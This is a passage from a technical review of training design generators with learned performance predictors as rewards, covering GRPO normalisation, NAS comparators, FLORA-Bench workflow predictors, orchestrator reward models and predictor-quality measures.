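where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With λ = 0.2, design B gains nothing further once its probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.36, and there is no further gain from lowering A's probability below 0.40. PPO also normally trains a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline.

This limit applies to each batch separately. The next batch starts from the updated generator, so ten 20% increases in a row multiply a probability by about six. With PPO, the generator therefore learns a predictor's mistakes more slowly, but it can still learn them. Limiting the total change requires another method, such as a penalty on KL divergence from the starting generator.

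GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the usual choice when the generator is a language model. It keeps the clipping but drops the critic, which saves memory. As *CALM* (2025) sets it out, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is

(its score − group mean) / group standard deviation

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains that GRPO makes any answer that scores below the group mean less likely, however good it is in absolute terms. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) notes that comparing answers within a group fits reward models that learned from comparisons. It also suits performance predictors trained with a ranking loss, because their scores need rescaling and GRPO rescales them when it divides by the group's spread.

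But dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify the predictor's errors. A group with scores of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.72 gets advantages of −1.22, +1.22 and 0. A group with scores of 0.9300, 0.9304 and 0.9302 gets the same advantages. If the predictor is typically off by 0.01, the order in the second group is little better than chance, but the generator learns from it just as strongly. Such closely scored groups become common late in a search, when most proposals resemble each other.

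A fairly simple precaution is to increase the tiny constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Setting it to about the predictor's typical error, here 0.01, shrinks the largest advantage to 0.76 in the first group and 0.02 in the second. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also works, but scores from a ranking loss then need to be rescaled another way.

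Normalising rewards within each task helps when one generator serves several tasks with different score ranges. In *ARCS*, Pathak (2026) trained a generator to fill in component values for 32 fixed types of circuit, with rewards from a real simulator rather than a predictor. Power converters could earn about 8 points and amplifiers only about 4. Before reinforcement learning, 45.4% of the generated circuits simulated successfully. After 5,000 REINFORCE steps with one baseline for all types, the figure was 43.5%. After 500 GRPO steps with rewards normalised within each type, it was 53.1%.

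Pathak blames the shared baseline, which tends to give amplifiers negative advantages and converters positive ones, but this can't be the full explanation. For each circuit type, a shared baseline cancels out on average, just as a constant bias does, so it should mainly add noise (though the noise may well be severe with only eight circuits per step). Also, the example of a type that REINFORCE made worse is the buck converter, whose success rate fell from 100% to 10%, even though the shared baseline should have favoured it as a power converter.

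### Rewarding the probability of a win

In *Contrastive Neural Architecture Search with Neural Architecture Comparators*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the clearest example of a learned predictor used as a policy-gradient reward. They argue that it is easier to tell which of two networks is better than to estimate either one's accuracy. Their predictor, the comparator, takes a candidate and a reference architecture and outputs the probability that the candidate is at least as accurate, which is used as the reward.

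The comparator encodes each network with a two-layer graph neural network, joins the two encodings and passes them through one final layer. It trains on pairs of measured networks, each labeled by which network did better. The 423 measured networks form 89,253 pairs, which Chen and colleagues count as an advantage over regression. Pairing does use the data more fully, but the pairs still contain only 423 measurements.

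The search alternates between four steps:

- It trains the comparator on the labelled pairs.
- It samples architectures from the generator and applies the policy-gradient update, with the win probability as the reward.
- It pairs up newly sampled architectures, lets the comparator label them and adds the most confident labels to the training data.
- Every 1,000 of the 10,000 iterations, it picks a new reference. The candidates are past references and recent samples, and the winner is the one with the highest average win probability against the others.

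New references are needed because of how the comparator is designed. Its last layer is linear, so it in effect adds a number for the candidate to a number for the reference and squashes the sum into a probability. Suppose two candidates contribute 1 and 2. Against a weak reference that contributes 4, they win with probabilities 0.993 and 0.998, which gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. Against a stronger reference that contributes −1.5, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62. The better reference spreads the rewards out without changing the order of the candidates.

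So the comparator behaves much like an ordinary predictor trained on pairs, and the results are consistent with this. The table shows results from searches of NAS-Bench-101 with 423 measured networks each, averaged over ten runs. The regression version predicts accuracy with a squared-error loss, and ReNAS is an earlier method that searches with scores from a ranking loss.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
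|---|---|---|---|
| Regression version | 0.430 | 89.51% ± 4.94 | 93.65% |
| ReNAS | 0.634 | 93.90% ± 0.21 | 94.11% |
| Comparator | 0.751 | 93.92% ± 0.18 | 94.22% |

The best network from the comparator search is the third best in the search space. Learning the order of networks instead of their accuracy values accounts for nearly all of the improvement in average accuracy, and the comparator's lead over ReNAS is tiny. The regression result is more worrying for using plain predicted accuracy as a reward, since some of the regression runs evidently ended with poor networks.

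Random search averaged 89.31% accuracy, but this isn't a fair baseline. The best of 423 random networks should lie in about the top 0.25% of the space. The best random result in ten runs was only in the top 1.29%, so the random searches don't seem to have kept the best network they measured. The evolutionary searches by Ji and colleagues are a tougher comparison. On the same benchmark, they reached 5.83% test error with 150 measurements and a pairwise loss, while the comparator search averaged 6.08% with 423. The two set-ups differ in detail, and the evolutionary searches kept measuring new networks as they went, whereas the comparator search took all its measurements at the start.

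Keeping the first reference throughout lowered the average accuracy from 93.92% to 93.39%, and replacing it with random samples gave 93.53%. The comparator's own labels are harder to justify. The search reached 93.60% without them and 93.92% when they made up half of each batch, but only 93.62% when they made up 30% of the batch and 93.60% when they made up 80%. These labels add no new measurements, and if the comparator has high confidence in a wrong prediction, it will train on its own mistake. Its choice of reference carries the same risk, since no real measurement confirms that the new reference is better than the old one.

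On two larger spaces, Chen and colleagues did compare the search with the best of the 1,000 networks used to train the comparator. The search found a more accurate network on both, with 77.3% against 76.7% on ImageNet and 97.41% against 97.33% on CIFAR-10. These gains are modest, and the ImageNet network found by the search needs about a quarter more computation than the best training network (482 million operations against 382 million). The comparator's training labels in both experiments were accuracies measured with shared weights. Training the shared network for ImageNet took 50 GPU-days and the search itself took 0.1, so the comparator saved only a small part of the total computing time.

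### Adding a prediction to a measurement

A predictor can also supply just part of the reward. Lin, A and colleagues (2022), in *WPNAS*, combined one with shared weights. Their generator holds a separate set of probabilities for each layer, and the policy-gradient reward for a sampled network is

log-likelihood + β₁ × predictor output − β₂ × operation count

The log-likelihood measures how well the network classifies images using weights inherited from one large shared network. The baseline is the same formula applied to the *greedy* design, which takes the most probable option in every layer. A sampled network therefore becomes more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy design.

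To train the predictor, Lin and colleagues sampled 200 networks, initialized them with the shared weights and trained each for another 30 epochs. This took 85% less time than training from scratch. The resulting ranking agreed with the ranking from full training at a tau of 0.7, so the predictor learned from approximate labels. It estimates how much a new network's accuracy differs from that of networks it has already seen.

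The parts of the method were added one at a time on NATS-Bench, a benchmark with one search space for a network's wiring and another for its layer sizes. The table shows the step that added the predictor to the reward.

| Space and dataset | Accuracy without → with predictor | Tau without → with predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring, CIFAR-10 | 93.38% → 93.76% | 0.666 → 0.698 |
| Wiring, CIFAR-100 | 69.63% → 71.11% | 0.728 → 0.730 |
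| Sizes, CIFAR-10 | 92.67% → 93.34% | 0.587 → 0.623 |
| Sizes, CIFAR-100 | 69.45% → 70.63% | 0.727 → 0.727 |

Accuracy rose in all four cases. In the last one, tau didn't change, yet the chosen network went from 622nd to 18th out of 32,768, so overall rank correlation evidently didn't capture what improved the search. The table gives one result per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. Lin and colleagues also never ran the search on the predictor alone, so their evidence supports using a prediction to supplement a measured signal. This is safer than replacing the measurement, because the two are less likely to be wrong about the same network.

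### Rewarding improvement

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Dominative Subspace Mining for Efficient Neural Architecture Search*, took another approach with a method called DSM-NAS. The search keeps a small pool of starting designs. The generator picks one of them, α, and changes up to a fixed number of its parts (three in the ImageNet experiments) to produce a new design β. The reward is

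score(β) − score(α)

and if this is positive, β replaces α in the pool. The idea is to stop the generator from returning to the best design every time when another one has more room to improve.

When the scores are predicted, the subtraction also cancels any prediction error that the two designs share, just as it cancels a constant bias. Two designs that differ in three parts probably share much of their error. But the generator chooses both α and β, so it can earn a high reward by pairing a starting design that the predictor underrates with a modified one that it overrates, even if the modified design is no better.

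The published results give little evidence about which effect is stronger. On NAS-Bench-201, DSM-NAS reached 72.76% accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over 500 runs, compared with 71.71% for plain REINFORCE and 71.54% for random search. But the rewards in this experiment were tabulated accuracies after 12 epochs of real training, so the result is evidence for the search method and not for surrogate rewards.

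Only the ImageNet experiments used a learned predictor as the reward. The search found a network with 79.9% accuracy, or 80.2% when the starting pool included well-designed networks. An earlier search, Once-for-All (OFA), had reached 80.0%. Chen and colleagues also compared rewarding improvement in the score with rewarding the score itself. Over ten runs, rewarding improvement gave 67.81% and rewarding the score gave 67.63%. Both figures are estimates from the accuracy predictor, so they don't establish whether the networks were really better.

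*GAE* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model trained with GRPO. Each new design's reward is its score from a real evaluation minus its parent's score. If all the designs in a group share one parent, this subtraction has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group mean and the parent's score cancels. The subtraction does matter in DSM-NAS, because the generator also learns which starting design to choose.

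### Combining performance and cost

The WPNAS reward subtracts a penalty for operation count, weighted by β₂, which is a simple way to steer the generator toward networks that need less computation. Suppose one network has a predicted accuracy of 0.75 and uses 400 million operations, and another has a predicted accuracy of 0.76 and uses 600 million. With a penalty of 0.0001 per million operations, the smaller network gets the higher reward, 0.71 versus 0.70. With a penalty of 0.00002, the larger one does, 0.748 versus 0.742.

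Lin and colleagues searched the DARTS space with two values of β₂. The stronger penalty produced a network with 2.4 million weights and 97.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the weaker one produced a network with 4.8 million weights and 97.70% accuracy. Researchers rarely know in advance how much accuracy to give up for a smaller network, and each new value of β₂ requires another search.

A hard limit on operations or latency avoids having to decide how much of either to trade for a higher predicted score. In the ImageNet experiments with DSM-NAS, a new design could enter the pool only if it needed fewer than 600 million operations. The winning designs came close to the limit, at 597 and 582 million. Such a limit works well for operations because they can be counted exactly. If the limit is on predicted latency, a generator working near it will tend to settle on designs whose latency the predictor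 underestimates.

Both approaches aim at a single best design. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a language model to produce a varied set of circuits. The reward is a circuit's *hypervolume contribution*, the amount by which it enlarges the region of outcomes that the set can match or beat. Suppose that lower delay and lower area are better, and that 10 is the worst acceptable value of each. The set already holds circuits at (4, 8) and (8, 4), which together cover a region of size 20. A new circuit at (6, 6) adds 4, so its reward is 4. One at (9, 9) adds nothing, because both existing circuits beat it on both measures.

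This reward needs no exchange rate, but it would be sensitive to errors in predicted values. If a predictor put the delay of a circuit at (9, 9) at 3, the circuit would appear to add 1 to the region and would earn a reward for an advantage it doesn't have.

### Language models as generators

*TOPCELL* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned predictor's score to train a language model for a narrow design task. The task involves standard cells, the small groups of transistors from which engineers assemble chips. Some arrangements of a cell's transistors are impossible to wire up in the space available. The model takes a cell with such an arrangement as input and outputs one internal connection, and a fixed algorithm rearranges the transistors around that connection without changing the cell's logic. The model therefore edits an existing architecture rather than generating a whole one.

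To build the predictor, Song and colleagues generated 7,918 cells covering every useful logic function of three inputs, and ran a full layout program on each to see whether it could be wired. They then trained a graph neural network to predict the outcome. They used its raw score as the reward for GRPO training on cells that had failed, and tested the results with the full layout program.

The 7-billion-parameter model made 53.0% of the failed test cells routable before training and 77.3% after. The best untrained model in the comparison reached 59.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edits the predictor scored highest reached only 57%, so the reinforcement learning contributed a good deal beyond the predictor itself.

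This is good evidence that a predicted score can train a language model to make designs that really work, but the conditions were favourable. Distribution shift was mild because the failed cells came from the same collection that trained the predictor, and a single rearrangement probably often leads to another cell in that collection. Song and colleagues don't report the predictor's accuracy or a run with real layouts as the reward. They also don't test the obvious alternative of scoring every permitted edit with the predictor and choosing the best, which should be quick for cells this small.

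Their loss may also fail to give GRPO the stronger signal they expect. It pushes the scores of routable and unroutable cells far apart, but GRPO divides by the spread of each group's scores, so stretching all the scores by the same factor does not change the signal.

The model also worked on larger cells for an older manufacturing process. It produced layouts of about the same quality as an exhaustive search, on average 86 times faster. The median speed-up over the ten cells was only about 17-fold, because the average is raised largely by one cell with a 562-fold speed-up.

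Several recent projects that train language models to write complete designs use real evaluations as the reward. *SAFTAC* (2026) uses GRPO and a simulator to train a model to write analog circuits. A circuit earns −1 if its structure is invalid, 1 if it meets every specification and 0 otherwise. When all the circuits in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A predictor with finely graded scores would almost always give the circuits different rewards, so the model would learn from those differences whether or not they were real.

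*From Search to Synthesis* (2026) uses verifiable rewards to train a model that writes agent workflows. *NNGPT* (2025) and *LEMUR 2* (2026) train models to write neural network code, and their rewards combine validity checks with the accuracy after a very short training run. In *LEMUR 2*, code loses 1 point if it fails the checks and gains 0.2 for each of three stages it passes. Any gain in accuracy over a baseline is added to the reward, so an improvement of five percentage points adds only 0.05.

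With GRPO, the influence of that small accuracy term depends on the rest of the group. Three valid networks with rewards of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65 get advantages of −1.14, −0.16 and +1.30. If a fourth network fails and gets a reward of −1, the first three advantages become +0.54, +0.57 and +0.62, so differences in accuracy hardly affect the update. A predictor that replaced the short training run would therefore have little influence while the model still wrote broken code, but once nearly all the code was valid, the predictor's ranking, including its errors, would determine almost the whole update.

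## Does this work for teams of language-model agents?

A team of language-model agents has an architecture in much the same sense as a neural network does. Its parts are the agents, each a call to a language model with its own role and written instructions (its *prompt*). The links determine which agents' outputs each agent reads. They also determine the order of the calls, because an agent can't start until the agents whose outputs it reads have finished. In a coding team, for example, a planner might send its plan to two programmers who work in parallel, and a tester might then run both programs. A search can change the roles, prompts, links and number of agents, but usually keeps the same underlying language model.

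Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances*, write such a team, or *workflow*, as a graph. Agent *i* has the prompt *p*ᵢ and produces the output

*y*ᵢ = *M*(task and the outputs *y*ⱼ of every agent *j* that feeds *i*, *p*ᵢ)

where *M* is the language model. A test of the team's final answer gives the score, which is 1 or 0 in their data.

Running a team on one question takes one model call per agent, and estimating its success rate takes many questions. The workflows Zhang and colleagues collected average about six agents. Measuring a single design on their 233 coding tasks takes about 1,400 calls per pass, and they make three passes to get stable labels. On their 2,400 reasoning questions, three passes take about 43,000 calls.

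Some generators instead write a new team for every question. Each reward then takes only one run of the team, but it shows only whether that run succeeded or failed, and training needs thousands of these rewards.

### FLORA-Bench

Zhang and colleagues built FLORA-Bench to find out whether a small model could replace these runs. It contains about 600,000 workflow-task pairs labelled as successes or failures. The workflows come from two automatic design systems. G-Designer adjusts the links between agents with a variant of REINFORCE, and AFlow rewrites workflows by tree search. The tasks cover coding, mathematics and multiple-choice reasoning. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that nearly every workflow solved or failed, because results on these tasks give little evidence about which workflow is better.

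Their predictor converts each agent's prompt into a list of numbers, passes messages along the links between agents for two rounds, and pools the agents into one description of the team. It then combines that description with an encoding of the task to predict success or failure. They tested five kinds of graph neural network this way.

On new pairs from the same system and the same kind of task, the networks were right 78% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the workflows by predicted success rate and measured what fraction of the true top *k* were in the predicted top *k*, which averaged 0.72. They then trained the networks on one system's workflows and tested them on the other's. The table shows averages over the five networks.

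| Tested on | Workflows | Accuracy, trained on same system | Accuracy, trained on other system | Overlap, same | Overlap, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, G-Designer | 739 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Coding, AFlow | 38 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics, G-Designer | 300 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, AFlow | 42 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning, G-Designer | 189 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
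| Reasoning, AFlow | 30 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Zhang and colleagues don't give *k*, but guessing would probably produce an overlap of around 0.5, since DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose language model that they prompted without training it on the data, scored 0.48. If so, 0.72 is a little under halfway from guessing to a perfect ranking, and 0.55 is barely better than guessing. Trirat and colleagues' more elaborate predictor had the same weakness.

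Changing the task reduced accuracy at least as much. After training on reasoning questions, the simplest of the five networks (a graph convolutional network, or GCN) judged only about a third of the coding and mathematics pairs correctly. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents on four different language models, and accuracy stayed above 80% with each. But they collected new labels and retrained the predictor for every model, so this doesn't show that a predictor would still work after the agents' model is upgraded.

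### What the random split hides

The 600,000 pairs contain at most 1,338 different workflows, and only 110 of these come from AFlow. Zhang and colleagues split the pairs at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. In AFlow's reasoning data, each of the 30 workflows appears with all 2,400 questions, so about 1,920 of each workflow's results are in the training set and 240 are in the test set. A predictor can score well on this test by learning how often each workflow succeeds and how hard each question is, without learning what makes a workflow good.

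Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the predictors with a plain lookup table of each workflow's average result, which would be a revealing test. An average over 1,920 results has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the table should rank the 30 workflows quite well, though it couldn't rank a 31st. The predictors' best overlap by far, 0.89, was on these same 30 workflows.

They also tested a small ordinary network that does no message passing. On AFlow's three sets of workflows, it judged 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 83% for the GCN. But both had an overlap of 0.77, so using the graph did not improve the ranking of workflows, which is what a search needs.

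The networks' weakest results with the same system came from G-Designer's mathematics and reasoning workflows, which use only four and five different prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that with so few prompts, the agents' descriptions become too similar during message passing. These weak results are discouraging for a search over links alone, because much of the difference between designs in these workflows is in their links.

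A better test would hold out whole workflows, so that none appears in both the training and test sets. The cross-system test does this but also changes the design system, which makes it harder than what a search within one system would face. The overlap for new workflows from a familiar system is probably between 0.55 and 0.72.

### Predicted rewards in AFlow

Zhang and colleagues also tested the predictor in a search. They ran AFlow on three benchmarks, once with real results as rewards, once with the GCN's predictions and once with random rewards. AFlow uses the rewards to choose which workflows to rewrite next and doesn't train a generator, so the results are evidence about guiding a tree search, not about policy-gradient training.

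| | HumanEval (coding) | MMLU (reasoning) | MBPP (coding) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with true rewards | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Score with predicted rewards | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Search time with true rewards | 728 s | 3,073 s | 3,180 s | 2,327 s |
| Search time with predicted rewards | 23 s | 15 s | 18 s | 19 s |

Using predictions instead of true rewards made the search about 125 times faster and lowered the average score by 0.1. Predictions beat random rewards by 0.11, so the random score was about 0.56. These scores are all success rates and can be compared directly. The predictor recovered about half of the gap between random and true rewards, and Trirat and colleagues' averages from a similar experiment give a figure of 55%.

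The loss is only 0.03 on HumanEval but 0.18 on MMLU, the source of the reasoning tasks on which the predictors had looked best. Zhang and colleagues report one score per benchmark with no measure of spread, so chance may explain part of the difference. But we would also expect this pattern if a predictor had learned 30 particular workflows well and then had to score new ones.

Each score is the success rate of all the workflows the search produced, not of the best one. A careful user would actually run the few most promising workflows and keep the best, which might recover some of the loss.

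The search times also exclude labelling the training data. For AFlow's reasoning workflows, labelling 72,000 pairs took about 1.4 million model calls, with three runs per pair and between six and seven agents per run. A search cost $2.28 on average with true rewards and about one cent with predictions, so the predictor has to be used in a great many searches before the savings cover the cost of labelling.

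The count of designs, *n* + *v* < *M*, leads to the same conclusion. AFlow produced only 30 to 42 workflows for each kind of task. If a typical search measures a few dozen workflows, *M* is no larger than the number the predictor learned from, and the predictor saves nothing on a first search. Any savings must come from reuse, but the predictor fails on other systems' workflows and on other kinds of task, so it can only be reused for searches that closely resemble the first.

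### Learning from pairs of plans

An *orchestrator* is a language model that breaks a task into parts and assigns them to sub-agents. Training one by reinforcement learning normally means running the sub-agents for every plan it proposes. In *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Tsang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a learned reward instead. Their method, Orchestration Reward Modeling, builds pairs from the intermediate outputs of multi-agent runs, each with a winner and a loser, without human labels. They fit a reward model to these pairs and use its scores to train the orchestrator without running the sub-agents.

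The reward model is a *Bradley–Terry model*, which converts the scores of two items into the probability that one beats the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it by giving each item a positive strength *p*, so that *i* beats *j* with probability *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). If each strength is written as exp(*r*), where *r* is the score that the model outputs, this becomes

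P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*r*ᵢ) / (exp(*r*ᵢ) + exp(*r*ⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)))

Training makes the observed winners as probable as possible, so the loss for a pair is

−log P(winner beats loser)

The loss is the ListMLE loss for a list of two. If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.2, the winner's probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the model reverses the scores, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

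Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. A plan that scores 3 on one task therefore isn't necessarily better than a plan that scores 2 on another. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for language models that call software tools, adds a term to the loss that keeps the scores centred on zero. GRPO avoids most of the problem because it only compares plans for the same task.

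Tsang and colleagues report that their method trains orchestrators with up to ten times fewer tokens. That is the maximum saving, not the average, and the practical saving also depends on where the pairs come from. A company that already has logs of its agents at work may need few extra calls to get them, but if someone has to run teams just to create the pairs, the total should include those tokens.

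They also use the reward model after training, to help choose among plans for the same task, and report accuracy gains of up to 8%. This optimizes against the reward model much less than training does, because the orchestrator isn't learning to produce high-scoring plans. Their term for the other use, "reward-guided training", could mean a policy gradient or something simpler, such as fine-tuning on the highest-scoring plans. These two methods shouldn't be treated as the same evidence, because repeated policy-gradient updates can take an orchestrator much further from the plans in the original pairs.

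The preprint, which Tsang and colleagues describe as work in progress, reports consistent gains on mathematics, web questions and multi-step reasoning questions. This is encouraging, but good results at the end of training don't show how much further training would be safe. Finding out requires running a sample of the orchestrator's plans at intervals, which uses some of the tokens saved.

*Orchestra-o1* (2026) also trains an orchestrator without running its sub-agents, and its training method is definitely a policy gradient, a variant of GRPO. The reward comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose language model, which rates each decision on format, validity, choice of tools and subtasks, and overall quality. Haiku receives the correct answer and an expert's decision for comparison. It is prompted rather than trained on measured designs, so it isn't strictly a predictor, but it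 replaces true evaluations in the same way.

The decisions come from situations reconstructed from expert runs. An orchestrator that makes a poor choice early will meet situations that never occurred in those runs, where the reward offers little guidance. Since Haiku compares each decision with the expert's, it may also score a good plan too low if the expert didn't think of it.

### Running the team for every reward

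*AgentConductor* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses true evaluations instead. Its orchestrator, a language model with 3 billion parameters, designs a new team for each programming problem. It estimates how hard the problem is, then writes a plan that lists the agents for each step and the earlier outputs each one reads. The agents run on GPT-4o-mini, and a tester runs the resulting program. If the program fails, the orchestrator receives the error messages and designs a second team.

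Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the orchestrator on 4,500 example plans, then trained it with GRPO. A plan that can't be read or breaks the rules gets a reward between −2 and −0.5. A valid plan gets 0.6 if its program doesn't compile, 0.7 if it crashes, 0.8 or 0.9 if it exceeds the memory or time limit, 1.0 if it gives a wrong answer and 1.5 if it passes. These graded rewards keep GRPO learning on hard problems, where every plan in a group may fail but some fail less badly than others.

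The trained orchestrator's teams solved 58.8% of APPS, a collection of competition problems. The next best system, a hand-designed software team called MetaGPT, solved 51.3%. Wang and colleagues describe the lead as 14.6 percentage points, but it is 7.5 points, or 14.6% in relative terms. Averaged over five coding benchmarks, the lead is 3.4 points.

Their tests with parts of the training removed show how much the results of real runs matter.

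| Training | Valid plans | Problems solved (APPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Example plans only, no reinforcement learning | 56.5% | 29.8% |
| Without the rewards for code errors | 96.4% | 35.5% |
| Without the reward for sparse teams | 83.2% | 52.6% |
| Full training | 100% | 58.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems the orchestrator's teams solved by 29 points with graded rewards for code errors, but by only 5.7 points without them, even though the orchestrator still learned to write valid plans. To replace those graded rewards, a learned reward would have to indicate which valid teams write better programs, and on FLORA-Bench predictors have done poorly at ranking workflows in particular.

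Even here, the reward isn't purely a measurement. It includes a hand-written formula that favours sparse teams, meaning those with fewer agents and links:

exp(*S*(agents) + 2*S*(links) + *S*(depth))

Each *S* is a number between 0 and 1, higher for a smaller or simpler team. On a hard problem, a chain of five agents gets a sparsity reward of 9.8 and a chain of ten gets 8.9. If this is added to the result of the run, as in the published formula, five agents with a wrong answer earn 10.8 and ten agents with a correct program earn 10.4. Wang and colleagues mention weights for the two parts without giving them, and their reported averages of about 5 suggest that the code scales the formula differently. The sparsity reward increased accuracy in their tests, so it evidently didn't do much harm, but a penalty on team size or complexity can still outweigh success even when success is measured perfectly.

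Other recent projects also run the team for every reward, and some use the runs to work out which parts of a design affected the reward. *COLLATOR* (2026) compares two designs that differ in a single field, so any difference in reward comes from that choice and noise in the runs. *E³-Orch* (2026) branches at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the outcomes. Both get more information about individual choices than plain REINFORCE does, but they have to run another team for each alternative they measure.

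*MAS-Gate* (2026) trains an orchestrator with GRPO on a reward that combines the correctness of the final answer with scores for each agent's impact, which come from models that stay fixed during training. This has the same advantage as Lin and colleagues' use of a predictor alongside shared weights. But each sample still needs a complete run, so the learned scores make the reward more informative without saving much computation.

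### The price of each choice

| Source of the reward | Team runs for each training sample | Needed beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real result | one or more | a way to check answers | calls and time |
| Real result plus learned scores | one | fitted scoring models | calls and time |
| Prompted judge | none | expert runs | bias towards the expert's choices |
| Reward model trained on pairs | none | logged runs | no warning when good scores stop meaning good plans |
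| Predictor trained on labelled workflows | none | thousands of labelled runs | new systems, tasks and agent models |

True evaluations can require fewer agent calls than one might expect. AgentConductor trains on batches of eight, with eight sampled attempts per group. If a batch means eight problems, each training step covers 64 attempts. Each attempt uses at most two teams of ten agents, so a step takes at most 1,280 agent calls, and the 110 steps in the published training curves take at most about 141,000.

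AgentConductor's training takes about a tenth as many calls as the 1.4 million behind FLORA-Bench's labels for AFlow's reasoning workflows. The agents' tasks differ, and a predictor needs less data than a full benchmark. But collecting even a tenth of those labels would take about as many calls as AgentConductor's training, so a predictor would save nothing on a single training run of this size.

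Either approach needs further runs when moved to a new domain. Wang and colleagues tried the trained orchestrator on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, with two new agent roles and no retraining. It solved 15.8%. After retraining with real runs on the new kinds of task, it solved 53.8% of a different selection from the same test. A predictor would also need new labels, which would be worth collecting only if the orchestrator needed far more reward scores than there were labels. That is most likely for teams that take minutes or hours per task, where even a few thousand real runs are impractical.

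## How can one tell whether a predictor is good enough to train on?

Researchers usually measure a predictor's quality on fixed sets of designs. These measurements help in choosing a predictor, but the generator's designs change as it trains, so a predictor used as a reward also needs checking during training.

### Five measures

*Mean squared error* is the same quantity as the squared-error loss. Its square root gives a typical error in the score's own units.

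*R-squared* compares the error with the spread of the true scores:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of the true scores)

A perfect predictor gets 1. One that outputs the average score for every design gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value.

Some researchers round predicted accuracies to the nearest 0.1 percentage point before computing *rank correlation*, so that differences smaller than the noise don't count. This version is called *sparse Kendall's tau*.

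*Top-k overlap*, which Zhang and colleagues used on agent workflows, must be compared with the overlap from random guessing, which is on average *k* divided by the number of designs. An overlap of 0.5 is no better than guessing for the top 50 of 100 designs, but it is excellent for the top 50 of 10,000, where guessing gives 0.005.

*Calibration* is the match between a predictor's stated uncertainty and its actual errors. If it predicts 93% for a set of designs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about 95% of those designs should fall between 92% and 94%.

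| Measure | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Squared error | whether to compare predictions with fixed limits or mix them with real measurements |
| R-squared | whether the predictor's values are better than a simple average |
| Rank correlation | which predictor to use in a search that needs only the order |
| Top-k overlap | how many finalists to measure in full |
| Calibration | whether to use the stated uncertainty to penalise doubtful designs or to choose the next measurements |

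All five depend on which designs are in the test, and this is where most misleading results come from.

### The order at the top

Suppose a predictor sorts 10,000 designs perfectly, except that it shuffles the best 100 at random. Only 4,950 of the roughly 50 million pairs lie within the best 100, and about half of those are in the wrong order. Kendall's tau is therefore 0.9999, and the top-100 overlap is perfect. But the predicted top ten contains, on average, only one of the true top ten, and the predicted winner is a random pick from the best 100.

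Real predictors fail more gradually. In the next table, the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points in every row, and only the spread of the true scores changes. The calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions and errors that are independent of the true scores.

| Standard deviation of true scores | R-squared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 points | 0.94 | 0.84 | 92% |
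| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.2 | −5.25 | 0.24 | 62% |
| 0.1 | −24 | 0.13 | 56% |

A random sample of the whole design space might give the first row. A generator that has learned to propose only good designs is closer to the last row, where the predictor ranks designs barely better than chance. There, 96% of the variance in predicted scores is error, so a policy gradient learns mostly from the predictor's mistakes.

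The third row also shows why one measure can't replace another. Its predictions have an R-squared of zero, so they estimate accuracy no better than always guessing the average, but they still order three in four pairs correctly.

Before training the generator with the predictor, researchers can test the predictor on good designs alone, or on designs from a source it hasn't seen, as in FLORA-Bench's cross-system test. Neither test shows exactly how well the predictor will do on the designs the generator eventually proposes.

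### The 2021 comparison of 31 predictors

White and colleagues' study is still a standard reference on predictor quality, although its predictors are now at least five years old. It compared 31 predictors at 154 combinations of set-up time and time per prediction, testing each on 200 random networks and averaging over 100 trials. On CIFAR-10 networks from NAS-Bench-201, only seven predictors were the best for any combination. Among those that need almost no time per prediction, graph networks and a method that also learns from unmeasured designs did well with few measurements, while boosted decision trees did best with many.

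One of their smaller experiments is more relevant to training a generator. They drew 50 random networks, kept the best five, and made 200 test networks by changing up to three parts of those five. Predictors that learn from measured designs ranked these networks much less accurately than they ranked random ones, even though their training data also came from small changes to networks in the test set. Many of these predictors started to get worse when they learned from more than about 56 trained networks. Scores from untrained networks and from partial training were about as accurate as they were for random networks.

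The best five of 50 random networks represent only around the top tenth of the space. A trained generator should produce much better designs than these, so its designs are probably even harder to rank.

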